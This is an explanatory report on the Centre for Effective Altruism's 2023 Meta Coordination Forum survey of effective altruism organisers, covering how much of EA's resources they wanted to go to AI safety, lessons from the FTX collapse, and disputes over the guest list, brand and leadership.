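# The 2023 Meta Coordination Forum Survey: What Effective Altruism's Organisers Thought About AI Safety, FTX and Community Building

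## Who was surveyed, and how to read their answers

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. People in it give to charities they judge unusually effective, choose careers with the same aim, and often debate which problems to prioritise. The usual candidates are global poverty, animal welfare and existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs much of the movement's shared infrastructure, including the EA Global conferences, the online EA Forum, support for local groups and a community health team.

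People in EA distinguish direct work from meta work. Direct work is work on a problem itself, such as distributing malaria nets or doing research on AI safety (technical and policy work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI). Meta work supports direct work, for example by starting a student group, recruiting researchers into a field or studying which causes to prioritise. The distinction is blurry, and five of the people surveyed complained that they could not tell whether something like AI policy advocacy was direct or meta.

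In August 2023 CEA sent a long questionnaire to 45 people it had invited to a private meeting about meta work, the Meta Coordination Forum. Forty-one of them answered, and CEA published a summary on 3 November. The answers matter mainly because many of the invitees ran or funded the organisations whose future the questions were about.

### The forum

*Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (Thomson, Dalton and michel, 2023) gave two reasons for thinking the moment pivotal. (michel is the username of Michel Justen, of the events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, or CEA.) The first was that the November 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of prominent EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, had eroded trust in EA among both members and outsiders. The second was that public interest in AI had surged after ChatGPT's release the same month, which changed what policy and recruitment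 projects could hope to achieve. CEA also had no permanent leader at the time. According to its *Mistakes we've made*, a public list of its errors, Max Dalton stopped being executive director in February 2023, and his permanent successor, Zach Robinson, took over in February 2024. Dalton, Robinson and Ben West, who ran CEA in between, were all on the guest list.

About 40 people attended the forum, held in late September in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its stated goal was to help them make better plans for the next two years. They heard updates from experts, discussed disputed questions of strategy, and at the end tried to settle who would take on which projects. They took no collective decisions, and CEA's overview, *Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023), stresses that each person left free to draw their own conclusions. Even so, people who control budgets and staff can change a movement's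 course without holding a vote. Thomson and colleagues acknowledged that the discussions might shape what attendees did, that the event might entrench them in their roles, and that the organisers had an interest in playing down its importance.

According to the EA Forum's *Meta Coordination Forum* topic page, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has held the meeting every year since 2016, first as the Leaders Forum, then as the Coordination Forum from 2020 and the Meta Coordination Forum from 2022. CEA admits that, before the first change of name, it had come to invite people disproportionately from organisations concerned with global catastrophic risks or committed to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. It concluded that it should not have kept calling them EA's leaders.

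Secrecy was the other sore point, and CEA had begun to change its approach. In January 2023, Labenz and Thomson (2023) wrote in *Summit on Existential Security 2023* that the events team wanted to be more open about its work, including invitation-only meetings. Publishing the survey was part of that effort.

### The four questionnaires

The main survey had three companions, and they differ a great deal in how much weight they can bear.

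| Questionnaire | Who received it | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-event survey | 45 invitees | 41 | 91% |
| Anonymous survey | The same 45 invitees | 23 | 51% |
| AI safety experts | 54 people the organisers chose | 19 | 35% |
| Community survey | Anyone who saw the announcement | 36 | Unknown |

Most invitees filled in the main survey in early August, about seven weeks before the forum. A separate, anonymous survey included the sensitive question of how far their organisations deferred to CEA and to Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of EA organisations.

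Justen, Base and Li, who ran the survey of experts for CEA, wrote to people at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research. All the respondents were already concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Eleven reported working on governance and eleven on technical problems, including three who reported both. Justen, Base and Li advised reading the results as the opinions of AI safety experts whom experienced CEA staff know well. This group is narrower than AI safety researchers in general, and probably friendlier to EA.

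The community survey is the weakest of the four. CEA advertised it in a single forum post, with a deadline a week later, and respondents selected themselves. Michel thought the results were probably unrepresentative of EA and wished in hindsight that the team had publicised the survey more. The team still sent a summary to the invitees shortly before they met.

### Reading the numbers

Invitees answered most of the attitude questions on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where 4 is neutral. CEA reported the mean, here called the agreement score, and the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the answers spread around that mean. The SD is 0 if everyone gives the same answer, 2 if the answers fall evenly across all seven options, and 3 if half the group picks 1 and the other half picks 7. Most SDs in this survey lie between 1.2 and 1.7, so invitees usually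 disagreed with each other a fair amount.

A mean near 4 can come from a largely lukewarm group or from two opposed camps, even when the SD is the same. All 41 respondents rated the statement that EA organisations and individuals should stop using or emphasising the term "community", with a mean of 3.98 and an SD of 1.49. In one hypothetical group of 40 people, 14 answer 4, six each answer 3 and 5, five each answer 2 and 6, and two each answer 1 and 7. This group is largely lukewarm. In a second group of 40, eight answer 2, twelve answer 3, twelve answer 5 and eight answer 6, which makes two opposed camps with nobody at 4. Both groups have a mean of exactly 4 and an SD of about 1.5.

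The 41 people who replied to the main survey can stand in very well for the full group of 45. If the four who did not reply had all answered 1 to the statement about "community", the mean for the full group would be 3.7. If they had all answered 7, it would be 4.2, and neither result would change the overall finding. The anonymous survey is a much weaker guide, because a mean of 4 from its 23 respondents would be compatible with anything from 2.5 to 5.5 for the whole group. Some questions in the main survey also had fewer answers because people skipped them. Only 31 gave a probability that EA is overlooking a major cause, and only 29 said how much the case for community building depends on advanced AI being a long way off.

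The high response rate reduces the error from people not answering, but the survey is still not a poll of EA, because CEA chose whom to ask based on their positions, their expertise or their usefulness to other attendees. The organisers said that the results were the average opinion of people who had accepted an invitation, and should not be taken as the views of EA or its leaders.

CEA also warned that respondents spoke for themselves and not for their employers. Some respondents said they had felt rushed, partly because CEA had told them the survey would take about 30 minutes, which it later called a significant underestimate. The team often used language models to summarise the written comments, and staff checked and edited most of these summaries but expected some errors to remain. The means and SDs do not depend on the summaries, but the tallies of comments do, so CEA's counts of how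 many respondents raised a point are best read as approximate.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and answered the survey, made a more basic complaint. In December 2023, after michel (2023) drew attention to the results again in *michel's Quick takes*, Habryka replied that the framing of the questions had been "pretty off" and that this jeopardised much of their value. He did not think the results would help anyone understand his own views much better, though he acknowledged that a survey like this is hard to write. Ollie Base, also of CEA, agreed that the team had not got the questions right.

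Like Habryka, several respondents noted that their answers depended on who "we" was in statements beginning "we should", and several thought that the statements set up false dichotomies. Someone who thinks CEA should stay out of AI safety but that other groups should expand into it has no good way to rate such a statement. This objection is harder to answer than the one about sampling, because a 91% response rate doesn't help if respondents interpreted the statements differently. The scores are most useful for concrete statements and least useful for overall judgments of EA.

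### The argument over the guest list

When CEA announced the forum, it expected 43 attendees and named 31 of them. Claire Zabel and James Snowden, both grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, helped draw up the list, which was meant to roughly reflect the meta work being done at the time. The survey went to nearly the same people, but Peter McIntyre is named only as a survey invitee and Joey Savoie only as an attendee.

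James Özden soon complained in the comments on the post by Thomson and colleagues that he could find only one listed attendee who worked mainly on animals, Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy. He suspected that one in 43, or about 2%, was below the share of meta spending that goes to animal causes, and he listed five animal organisations that might have sent someone. Jonas Vollmer, who was attending, replied that hardly anyone there did meta work for a single cause, and that many people doing such work for AI safety had not been invited either. That is a fair point about the event's purpose, but it leaves open whether the generalists who attended leaned towards one cause.

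The longest exchange was about the people who run local and national groups. James Herbert, co-director of the Dutch national organisation, saw none of them on the public list. Dalton replied that CEA had invited a few, such as Anne Schulze. Herbert pointed out that she co-directed Effektiv Spenden, which he did not count as a community-building organisation. Dalton then named Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who said he had spent most of the previous two years building EA and AI safety groups at MIT and Harvard, but agreed that this was quite different from running a city or national group. Dalton had already conceded that he wasn't sure CEA had struck the right balance.

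Caleb Parikh, another attendee, thought the gap might not matter, since several of those invited had organised groups in the past or worked closely with people who still did. A commenter named Rockwell, who helped run one of the regional organisations, argued that such experience quickly becomes outdated. Organisers like her dealt with newcomers and members every day, compared notes across countries, and had changed their thinking noticeably in the four months before the forum. She wanted the group leaders who held CEA grants to choose at least one representative. Patrick Gruban, whose organisation in Germany supported 27 local and university groups, made a similar but milder case, accepting that a seat for every kind of group would make the forum very large. Rockwell's argument seems stronger than Parikh's for a survey with so many questions about community building, because the missing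 people had the most recent first-hand evidence.

People also disagreed about withholding the names. Guy Raveh, a commenter, objected to people directing important decisions "from the shadows", and thought the past year's scandals had shown how much oversight mattered. Stephen Clare thought the benefits of publishing the names were fairly small compared with the personal reasons someone might have for privacy. Vaidehi Agarwalla said one likely reason was that, after FTX, a public link to EA could hurt people whose direct work depended on partners outside it. Raveh replied that those people could choose not to attend.

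*Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (Rodriguez, Thomson and Labenz, 2024) again gave an incomplete list, although this time it included Gruban. Raveh objected again, and one of the organisers replied that some people with valuable things to contribute would not come if their names were public.

CEA named only 31 of the 45 survey invitees, so outsiders cannot count how many of the whole group worked on AI, animals or poverty. Özden's 2% may be right or too low. The missing information matters most for the questions about dividing money and people between causes, because respondents are likely to favour the problems they already work on.

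Few people seem to have paid much attention to the answers. The announcement received 44 comments on the EA Forum, while the results received one. Base blamed CEA for publishing the results just before an EA Global conference and not sharing them anywhere else. Herbert had hoped to use the survey to plan his organisation's 2024 strategy but found it only slightly helpful. He had wanted to know, among other things, how large the invitees thought the EA community should be in five years and which skills were scarce outside AI safety.

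CEA had also promised to publish a list of the projects discussed at the forum's closing session, so that others could see which ones still needed someone to take them on. It dropped the plan on 4 December 2023 because the earlier posts had attracted little attention, staff would have had to check with each project's owner what could be made public, and they were busy preparing another event.

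## The share of resources for AI safety, compared across years

In 2023, invitees on average wanted 47% of EA's resources to go towards reducing existential risk from advanced AI. People at the same forum gave AI about 30% in 2019 and 27% in 2024. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2023 question treated meta work differently. After a rough correction, the 2023 figure is still the highest, about nine points above 2019 and fifteen above 2024.

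### What the 2023 invitees wanted

CEA asked invitees what "rough percentage of resources" EA, "broadly construed", should devote to each of six areas over the next five years. It defined the areas by what or whom the work should be "in service of", so a course that recruits AI safety researchers would count towards AI rather than community building. Thirty-eight invitees answered, and CEA rescaled their answers to add up to 100%.

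| Work in service of | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing existential risk from advanced AI | 47% | 18 |
| Humans in the near term, for example through work on global poverty | 14% | 11 |
| Animals in the near term, for example on farms | 12% | 9 |
| Reducing existential risk from pandemics and biotechnology | 12% | 6 |
| Improving the long-term future other than by reducing existential risk | 9% | 7 |
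| Reducing existential risk from other sources | 7% | 5 |

An SD of 18 is large. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of the invitees wanted AI to get either less than 29% or more than 65%. The three existential-risk areas add up to about 65%, and CEA gave an SD of 28.5 for this total. That is almost exactly the sum of the three separate SDs, the highest value the SD of the total could take. CEA probably added them up, in which case invitees agreed more about the total share for existential risk than they appear to from the reported SD.

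Two respondents objected that money and labour need different splits. Their objection was reasonable, because EA already divided the two very differently. According to *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, global health received 44% of EA funding in 2019 but only 6% of the labour of the most engaged people, while AI received 10% of the funding and 18% of the labour. An invitee who thought mainly about hiring and one who thought mainly about grants could therefore give very different answers even if they agreed on how to divide both money and labour.

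A few respondents thought AI safety should probably separate from EA and become its own movement. The question is nearly impossible for them to answer, because they might want the world to do far more AI safety work but EA itself to do less. CEA also told attendees not to put much weight on the percentages, because it did not consider the group expert in dividing resources between causes.

### Too much AI, or too little

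When CEA asked which mistakes EA might be making, three respondents worried that resources were shifting too heavily towards AI safety, and another worried that EA was not updating enough on AI progress. Both worries could be right, because AI can advance faster than EA expected while the case for EA funding AI safety weakens now that governments and other funders have started paying attention. Another suggestion in the survey was to re-examine how far EA's focus on AI had depended on the field being neglected.

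The worry about investing too much in AI safety also appeared in the 2019 survey. One respondent feared that EA was making too big a bet on AI, which they thought likely to prove "a damp squib", a forecast that now looks wrong. Another feared overfunding, a concern that doesn't depend on AI being a disappointment.

Justen and colleagues asked their 19 AI safety experts a similar question, but about the next one to two years. Those who answered directly gave figures spread widely between about 20% and about 100%. One thought 50% was reasonable. Another, who expected advanced AI very soon, could imagine anything from somewhat less than the current share to everything, and noted that other problems had not become less important and that people can't easily switch between causes. Two said that much of EA's best talent was already going into AI safety, and a few doubted that extra spending on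 it was doing much good at the time.

Justen and colleagues also gave the experts a reference point by telling them to assume that AI safety currently received 30% of EA's resources. At least one respondent worked from that number, first down to 25% and then back up to above 30%. The assumption looks high, because Tyler Maule's estimate from November 2023, quoted in *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)*, put all longtermist causes together at 16.2% of funding and global health at 70.4%. If that is right, AI safety could have had 30% of all resources only by taking well over 30% of the labour. Without the prompt, an expert who believed the true share was lower, and who thought mainly in terms of "more" or "less", might have given a lower number.

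### The surveys of 2017 and 2018

80,000 Hours' 2017 and 2018 surveys asked respondents to compare the cost-effectiveness of donations to four funds, rather than asking for shares of resources. In *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), the median respondent thought the funds for EA community building and the long-term future were about equally cost-effective, ten times as good as the animal welfare fund and twenty times as good as the global development fund. *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) asked how much money each of the other funds would need to do as much good as $1,000 for the community fund. The long-term fund came out about 1.7 times as cost-effective as the community fund.

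These ratios measure the value of a little extra money, so they can't be converted into shares of total spending. Someone might think that the next dollar for AI safety does twenty times as much good as the next dollar for malaria nets, and still want most of the money to go to nets, because a modest sum would pay for every good AI project available. There was also no separate fund for AI. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the answers might partly reflect confidence in the funds' managers, or the fact that the manager of the community and long-term funds had less other money to give to those areas.

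The choice of respondents drew criticism from the start. A commenter on *Survey of leaders in the EA community*, which discussed the 2017 answers, sorted the respondents' employers by cause and concluded that nobody should treat this as a general survey of EA leaders' views on causes. In 2018, by 80,000 Hours' own count, ten respondents worked on the long-term future and two on poverty. To test whether this affected the results, it also surveyed some people at poverty and animal charities who had identified with EA before taking their jobs. Their median answers valued the long-term fund the same as the community fund, the animal fund a third higher, and the global development fund at a third of the community fund's value. The long-term fund still did well among these people, who had reason to favour other causes, but the enormous ratios were gone.

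### Putting 2019, 2023 and 2024 on one scale

The first comparable percentages come from 2019, when CEA and 80,000 Hours sent a survey to 56 people and received 33 replies. They asked how EA should divide its resources over the next five years. These resources included some of Open Philanthropy's funding, possible gifts from other large donors, and the work and influence of the roughly 1,000 most engaged people. On average, respondents gave 54.3% to long-term causes, 23.5% to short-term causes and 20.3% to meta work. A commenter on the results put AI's share at about 30%.

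The 2024 answers come from Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, worked with CEA and 80,000 Hours to survey 25 attendees, who had 30 minutes during the forum to respond. A shorter version went to other EA organisations, but only seven people replied. On average, attendees gave AI 26.8% of resources. Global health got 15.7% and farm animals got 14.7%, ahead of community building in and around EA (10.2%) and biosecurity (8.2%), while most other causes got 3–5%. Answers for AI ranged from about 5% to about 45%, so the highest was slightly below the average among invitees in 2023.

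The 2019 and 2024 lists had separate entries for meta work, and the 2023 list did not. Money for a student group that mostly produces AI safety researchers therefore belonged under AI in 2023 but under community building in the other years, leaving less for AI in those years.

One way to correct for this is to remove meta work from the 2019 and 2024 answers and scale up the rest to 100%. In 2024, the meta share was 15.7%, made up of 10.2% for community building and 5.5% for research on which causes to prioritise, so the corrected AI share is 26.8 ÷ 84.3, or 32%. The same calculation is possible for the 2020 forum, which was more heavily weighted towards longtermist organisations, using unofficial results reported by 80,000 Hours.

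| Forum | AI share as answered | Meta work listed separately | AI share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 30% | 20.3% | about 38% |
| 2020 | 28% | 23% | 36% |
| 2023 | 47% | none | 47% |
| 2024 | 26.8% | 15.7% | 32% |

The correction assumes that meta work serves each cause in proportion to that cause's share of direct work. This may well be wrong, since a lot of EA community building has aimed at AI safety, but it would have to be very wrong to change the ranking. If all the meta work in the 2024 answers had served AI, AI's share would have been 42.5%, still below 47%. AI's 2019 share would match its 2023 share only if more than four fifths of meta work had served AI.

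The corrected share for 2019 is uncertain because that year's figure for AI is only a commenter's approximation. If the true value was 27%, the corrected share is 34% rather than 38%. Rethink Priorities described AI's shares in 2019 and 2024 as similar, which fits either figure. The 2023 question also gave research on cause prioritisation as an example of improving the long-term future by other means, so that kind of meta work had a category in 2023 too. Removing only community building from the other years' answers gives about 34% for 2019 and 30% for 2024, which makes 2023 stand out more.

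Other differences are harder to correct. In 2019 AI work appeared on the list twice, once for people who expected advanced AI soon and once for people who expected it later. People answering such questions tend to give something to every option, so the double entry may have raised AI's total. The long list in 2024 probably lowered it. The 2024 question about specific causes also used the phrase "financial resources", which gave anyone who took it literally a reason to give AI less, because global health can absorb far more money than AI safety can. Respondents still wanted AI's share of the money to grow. They gave it 26.8%, while a commenter estimated that 17.8% of Open Philanthropy's grants in 2024 went to its programme on risks from advanced AI.

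Attendees in 2024 also answered a broader question about "resources", without the word "financial". They gave 45.2% to longtermist causes, 23.8% to animals in the near term and 22.6% to humans in the near term. Leaving out the remaining 8%, the longtermist share was 49%, compared with equivalent shares of 70% in 2019 and 74% in 2023. So the drop after 2023 extended well beyond AI, and the word "financial" can't explain it.

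The change in guests can probably explain much of the drop. Rethink Priorities said that organisers had chosen the 2024 attendees with a particular focus on EA's brand and funding, and warned that the group might not be representative of EA decision-makers. The guest list would have had to change a lot, though. To bring the 2023 mean down from 47% to 32%, CEA would have had to replace about 15 of the 38 respondents, each wanting the average share for AI, with people who wanted only 10%. Some invitees may also have changed their minds, but nobody has published answers that track the same people across years.

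Two people who took the 2024 survey wrote afterwards that they had felt rushed. David Moss, one of its designers, suggested that it might sometimes be better to ask whether a cause should get more or fewer resources than it does now. That question would be easier to answer and would remove most of the problem with meta work. CEA does not appear to have published a survey from a 2025 or 2026 forum, so the 2024 answers seem to be the latest.

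### Whether the shares speak for the community

Critics of the 2019 results objected to the longtermist lean of the forum's guest list. It included six people from Open Philanthropy and four from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre concerned with existential risk, but nobody from the charity evaluator GiveWell.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied with data from the 2019 EA Survey, a questionnaire open to anyone in the community. Among the roughly 450 respondents who rated their own engagement with EA at 5 out of 5, 48% named a longtermist cause as their top priority, 28% a meta cause and 24% a near-term one. The forum's respondents had wanted to give these categories 54%, 20% and 24% of resources. Adding people who rated their engagement at 4 lowered the longtermist figure to 43%. Global poverty and climate change were the most popular causes among those who chose 3. Todd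 concluded that the forum represented the most engaged 1,000 to 2,000 people pretty well, and that the main divide was between this core and everyone else.

He acknowledged that he was comparing different things. Everyone in a group can think AI is the top cause without wanting all the resources to go to it. Commenters gave a more serious reply when they asked how the core had come to agree with the forum. One, Denise, argued that longtermism had become dominant enough to put people off, so someone with unchanged views, donations and career plans might now report being less engaged. Another thought it would be no great success if leaders represented the community because people who didn't share their vision had left.

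Todd had anticipated part of this, and had checked that users of the EA Forum, a group defined without asking about engagement, held similar views. This check is limited because people who disagreed could have left the Forum too. He also answered that, if people were leaving, the problem was that the core's unusual priorities drove them away, not that leaders failed to represent the core. This is true, but it concedes that the core may agree with its leaders partly because people who disagreed left. Moss added that many people had switched to longtermist causes over the years, though he thought it quite possible that others had dropped out before the data began in 2017. Denise suggested that some people may have switched because they felt they had to appear longtermist to keep their access to the community.

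In December 2023, the EA Survey's team asked about 600 people to divide EA's resources between causes. In a reply to a comment on *Announcing surveys on community health causes and harassment*, the team said it had matched the wording of the forum's question, which allows a closer comparison. Respondents gave AI 23.2%, about half of what the forum's invitees had given it four months earlier, and gave global health and development 29.7%. Highly engaged respondents gave AI only somewhat more, so the invitees' answers in 2023 were not representative of the engaged community.

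The 2024 forum was closer than the 2023 forum to the views of highly engaged people in EA. Its attendees wanted 45.2% of resources to go to longtermist causes, compared with 38.9% among highly engaged respondents to that year's EA Survey. 2023 therefore looks like an exception, which makes its figure of 47% a poor guide to what EA's decision-makers usually want.

### Cause X

All these percentages divide resources between causes that EA already knows about. CEA also asked how likely it was that EA was overlooking a "Cause X", a cause that deserves over 20% of its resources but currently receives little attention. In 2019, 25 people gave a mean probability of 42.6% and a median of 36.5%. In 2023, 31 invitees gave a mean of 26% and a median of 10%. The typical invitee had become much more confident that EA was not missing a cause that big, while a minority with high estimates kept the mean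 up.

The question's wording makes that reading uncertain. Three people refused to answer in 2023 because of problems with the definitions. Respondents complained that the question had no time frame, that "little attention" was vague, and that the answer depended on how broadly one defined a cause. Comments from 2019 show the same dependence on definitions. One person's answer was close to 100% if narrow bets on particular technologies counted, and 70% otherwise. Another gave more than 70% for new angles within existing causes that could become fields of their own, but less than 25% for a new cause as large as the top few. CEA recorded the first person's answer as 70% and left the second's out of the average.

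The 20% threshold is also very high. In 2023 only AI reached it, and the next largest area got 14%, so a Cause X would have needed a larger share than every area except AI. One respondent in 2019 gave a probability of just 10% for a similar reason. They expected EA to find new effective causes, but doubted that anyone could be sure enough about one to give it a fifth of the resources.

Some invitees in 2023 thought that EA had already searched hard and found little. Others expected a discovery to become more likely in a world transformed by AI. Their candidates included digital sentience (named by three people), whole brain emulation (two) and the governance of a world with very advanced AI (two). Others proposed invertebrate welfare, preventing war and promoting economic growth. An invitee who counted digital sentience as part of AI would not have seen it as a gap.

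## Brand, leadership and strategy after FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had gone into finance to give his earnings away, and by 2022 he was EA's most famous donor. FTX's grantmaking arm, the Future Fund, paid for EA organisations, retreats and conferences. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism* page, CEA had received nearly $14 million from the Future Fund and over $34.7 million from Open Philanthropy by August 2022. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its customers lost money they had deposited. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud on 2 November 2023, the day before CEA published the survey results. The invitees had answered the survey before his trial.

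Zach Robinson, CEA's chief executive since 2024, had led the American arm of Effective Ventures, CEA's parent organisation, through the crisis. In a comment on the EA Forum in autumn 2026, he wrote that EA institutions had lost tens of millions of dollars, years of people's work, and trust that had taken years to rebuild even partially because of the collapse. In a conference talk, *Three journeys for effective altruism* (2024), he cited an "extremely rough" analysis in which over 70% of stories about EA were positive in the three months before the collapse and over 70% were negative in the three months after. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024), he acknowledged that some people in EA had felt "confused, abandoned, or betrayed" by some of its leaders and institutions.

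### What the invitees changed, and what they learned

CEA asked invitees how much they had changed their work because of FTX, from 1 (no change) to 7 (very significant change). The midpoint, 4, means a fair amount of change. The mean answer was 4.2 (SD 1.7). When CEA asked how much the average forum attendee should change, the mean was 4.0 (SD 1.5).

The invitees reported changing roughly as much as they wanted others to change, which may mean they thought they had already done their share. But some may have read "should change" as further change still to come, in which case they thought a lot remained to be done. Invitees also had an obvious motive to believe that they had responded well to the crisis.

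In their comments, invitees drew the following lessons.

| Lesson | Invitees | What they suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Improve governance | 7 | More varied funding, better whistleblowing systems, less reliance on a few people and organisations |
| Prepare for crises | 6 | Response teams, scenario planning, ready-made communication plans |
| Vet and oversee leaders | 5 | Checks on funders and leaders, less tolerance of bad behaviour, removal of those responsible for the crisis |
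| Communicate better | 5 | Earlier warnings, a wider range of people speaking for EA |
| Be more sceptical | 4 | Less trust by default, earlier advice from experts |
| Learn how people act in crises | 3 | Allowance for stress, awareness that everyone may wait for someone else to act |
| Adopt sturdier principles | 3 | Integrity and humility, promotion of virtues over particular people, rejection of naive consequentialism |

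Naive consequentialism is the habit of doing whatever seems likely to have the best results, even if that means deceiving people or breaking rules. Only three comments fell under this heading, and no lesson came from more than seven of the 41 respondents. The others didn't necessarily disagree, because people rarely write everything they think in a comment box.

Much of the list is about coping with a disaster rather than preventing one. Ordinary financial checks might have exposed FTX beforehand, whereas crisis teams and better press work would only have helped EA in the weeks after the collapse. Robinson pointed out in his 2024 talk that FTX had no chief financial officer, no active board oversight and no significant vetting of its finances by investors. He thought EA needed more lawyers, accountants and HR specialists, and would fail if it kept treating intelligence and shared values as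 a substitute for expertise.

Past forums had emphasised building trust between attendees, but in 2023 the organisers, Thomson and colleagues, wanted people to learn when to trust each other and when not to. They warned that being invited did not prove that someone was trustworthy.

When CEA asked what mistakes EA might be making, three invitees feared that it was learning too little from FTX, three that it was overreacting to setbacks such as FTX, and two that it was becoming too risk-averse. These fears are compatible, because EA could give up on ambitious projects and still fail to check its donors.

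A similar disagreement began in September 2026, when *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) announced that the funding platform Manifund had hired Ellison, who had run FTX's sister trading firm and gone to prison for her part in the fraud. ("Carol" was the pseudonym she had been using at Manifund.) Austin Chen wrote that he believed in redemption and felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had given his earlier venture its first funding. Robinson also believed in second chances, but thought Ellison had not yet earned a role with influence over money and philanthropy. He wrote that EA had once before extended trust "too easily and too fast", and that CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform at its events for the foreseeable future.

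### Rowing and steering

CEA asked invitees whether EA's overall direction called for rowing, which meant accelerating the current trajectory of the EA community and brand, or steering, which meant correcting it. Thirty-nine invitees answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers meant more support for steering. The mean was 4.51 and the standard deviation was 1.63.

CEA reported that most respondents favoured steering, with some support for both extremes. The lean is weak, since the mean is only half a point above the middle of the scale, less than a third of the standard deviation. The mean would have stayed above the middle, at 4.04, even if the other six invitees had all chosen 1, but the group was too divided to have given anyone a mandate to change course.

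The people who wanted to steer EA also disagreed about its direction. Five wanted to return EA to its original principles and improve the quality of its reasoning, rather than just pursue growth. Three wanted AI safety and longtermism to have their own brands or groups. Two wanted more formal institutions and more attention to the harms that growth can cause. Some of these plans are compatible, because separating AI safety from the EA name is one way to restore a movement concerned with many causes. But someone who thinks that EA's principles lead directly to AI safety could see the separation as a retreat from those principles.

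The comments about rowing make the scale even harder to interpret. Two invitees thought EA could row by promoting earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate, rather than by expanding the whole brand. Two saw little sense in rowing much harder until EA had settled its direction. Four wanted a balance, and some commenters suggested alternating as circumstances changed. Someone who wanted a year of steering followed by hard rowing could reasonably have answered 4, and so could someone with no opinion.

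### Four statements about brand and leadership

The invitees also gave agreement scores to four more specific statements.

| Statement, in short | Answers | Agreement score | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA organisations and individuals should stop using or emphasising the term "community" | 41 | 3.98 | 1.49 |
| People should promote effective giving independently of EA | 40 | 4.65 | 1.46 |
| People in EA should engage more with established institutions and networks instead of with each other | 40 | 4.93 | 1.25 |
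| EA has a leadership vacuum that someone needs to fill | 39 | 4.85 | 1.63 |

On average, the invitees were neutral about dropping the word "community". The statement combined two proposals, since an organisation can stop emphasising a word without giving it up. The choice also mattered because people in a community share a reputation. In an August 2024 post on CEA's direction, Robinson gave the example of a scandal involving someone in AI safety damaging the credibility of animal welfare activists.

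The same worry is a good reason to promote effective giving (donating to the charities that do the most good with the money) under its own name. A donor who wants to pay for malaria nets doesn't need to take on EA's reputation as well. The invitees leaned towards promoting it "independently", which could mean running separate campaigns alongside EA's own or EA leaving the subject to others. The role of giving was also a topic for the forum itself, and the EA Forum's *Meta Coordination Forum 2023* page lists a memo on it by Sjir Hoeijmakers, an invitee who now heads the giving platform Giving What We Can.

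Engaging with established institutions had the highest score of the four and the smallest spread. One invitee thought that closer ties between pandemic preparedness and established institutions could lead to more valuable work without using up scarce EA resources. Another worried that EA cared too much about whether people were "aligned" with it and too little about professional expertise. The statement used the words "instead of", so an invitee who wanted more contact with outsiders and just as much within EA had no good way to answer.

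The leadership statement combined two claims, that EA had a leadership vacuum and that someone needed to fill it. At least one invitee accepted the first but rejected the second, and wanted leaders to be more explicit about how decentralised EA was. Some others wanted more people to step forward but doubted that the right people existed. Another pointed out that "leadership" could mean many things. Invitees had to accept both claims to agree fully, so belief in a vacuum was probably more common than the score of 4.85 suggests, and support for any particular kind of leader was probably less common. CEA's lack of a permanent head at the time may also have raised the score.

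### Visions of what EA should become

CEA published short summaries of a dozen visions for EA, without saying how many people held each one. They differ most over whether EA is something people belong to. Some invitees pictured a thriving, diverse community or a high-trust professional network, while others pictured a set of ideas that would start people on a path to doing good, after which they might have little more to do with EA. One vision consisted mainly of publications and seminars, with status going to those who contributed to understanding. In another, EA would prove its competence by influencing policy, industry and philanthropy.

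The visions also differ on what should happen to EA's causes. One respondent wanted to split EA into an AI-focused community and a possibly smaller one devoted to what only EA offers. Another wanted EA to return to its roots as a movement with many causes and to have a brand that institutions would be proud to adopt. In a third vision, EA would supply money, talent and rigorous thinking to other fields without expecting allegiance from the people in them.

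One invitee thought EA had to choose between being a widespread, welcoming movement and being a weirder exploration of unconventional ideas, and that it was currently stuck in between. That is probably too strict, since a movement can welcome newcomers and still hold seminars on odd ideas. But the tension matters for EA's brand, because a message that appeals to a government department may bore the people who joined EA for its strange ideas.

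Invitees also differed on which mistakes they feared. Four thought EA's culture put too little emphasis on values such as humility, integrity and kindness. Three thought people cared too much about reactions and drama inside the community and should look outwards. Two blamed poor communications for linking EA to narrow interests or weird ideologies, while one thought EA was becoming too bureaucratic and too concerned with public relations. Two worried about burnout and low morale among leaders. One invitee thought EA might be growing too much and another too little.

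### Deference and dependence on one funder

In the anonymous survey, 23 invitees rated how much their organisation ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy and to CEA when setting priorities, from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference). The mean was 4.4 for Open Philanthropy (SD 1.6) and 2.1 for CEA (SD 1.3). The gap is large enough to take seriously despite the low response rate, because it would disappear for the full group only if the other 22 invitees deferred more to CEA than to Open Philanthropy, by an average of 2.4 points.

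The question did not distinguish between deferring to someone out of respect for their judgment and deferring because of dependence on their money. Money clearly mattered at CEA. Robinson wrote in 2024 that most of its funding came from a single Open Philanthropy team focused on risks from emerging technologies. He said he would probably feel it was wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare, and CEA also had to make progress on the measures its funders cared about. An organisation that ignored CEA's views could therefore still encounter Open Philanthropy's priorities at CEA's conferences.

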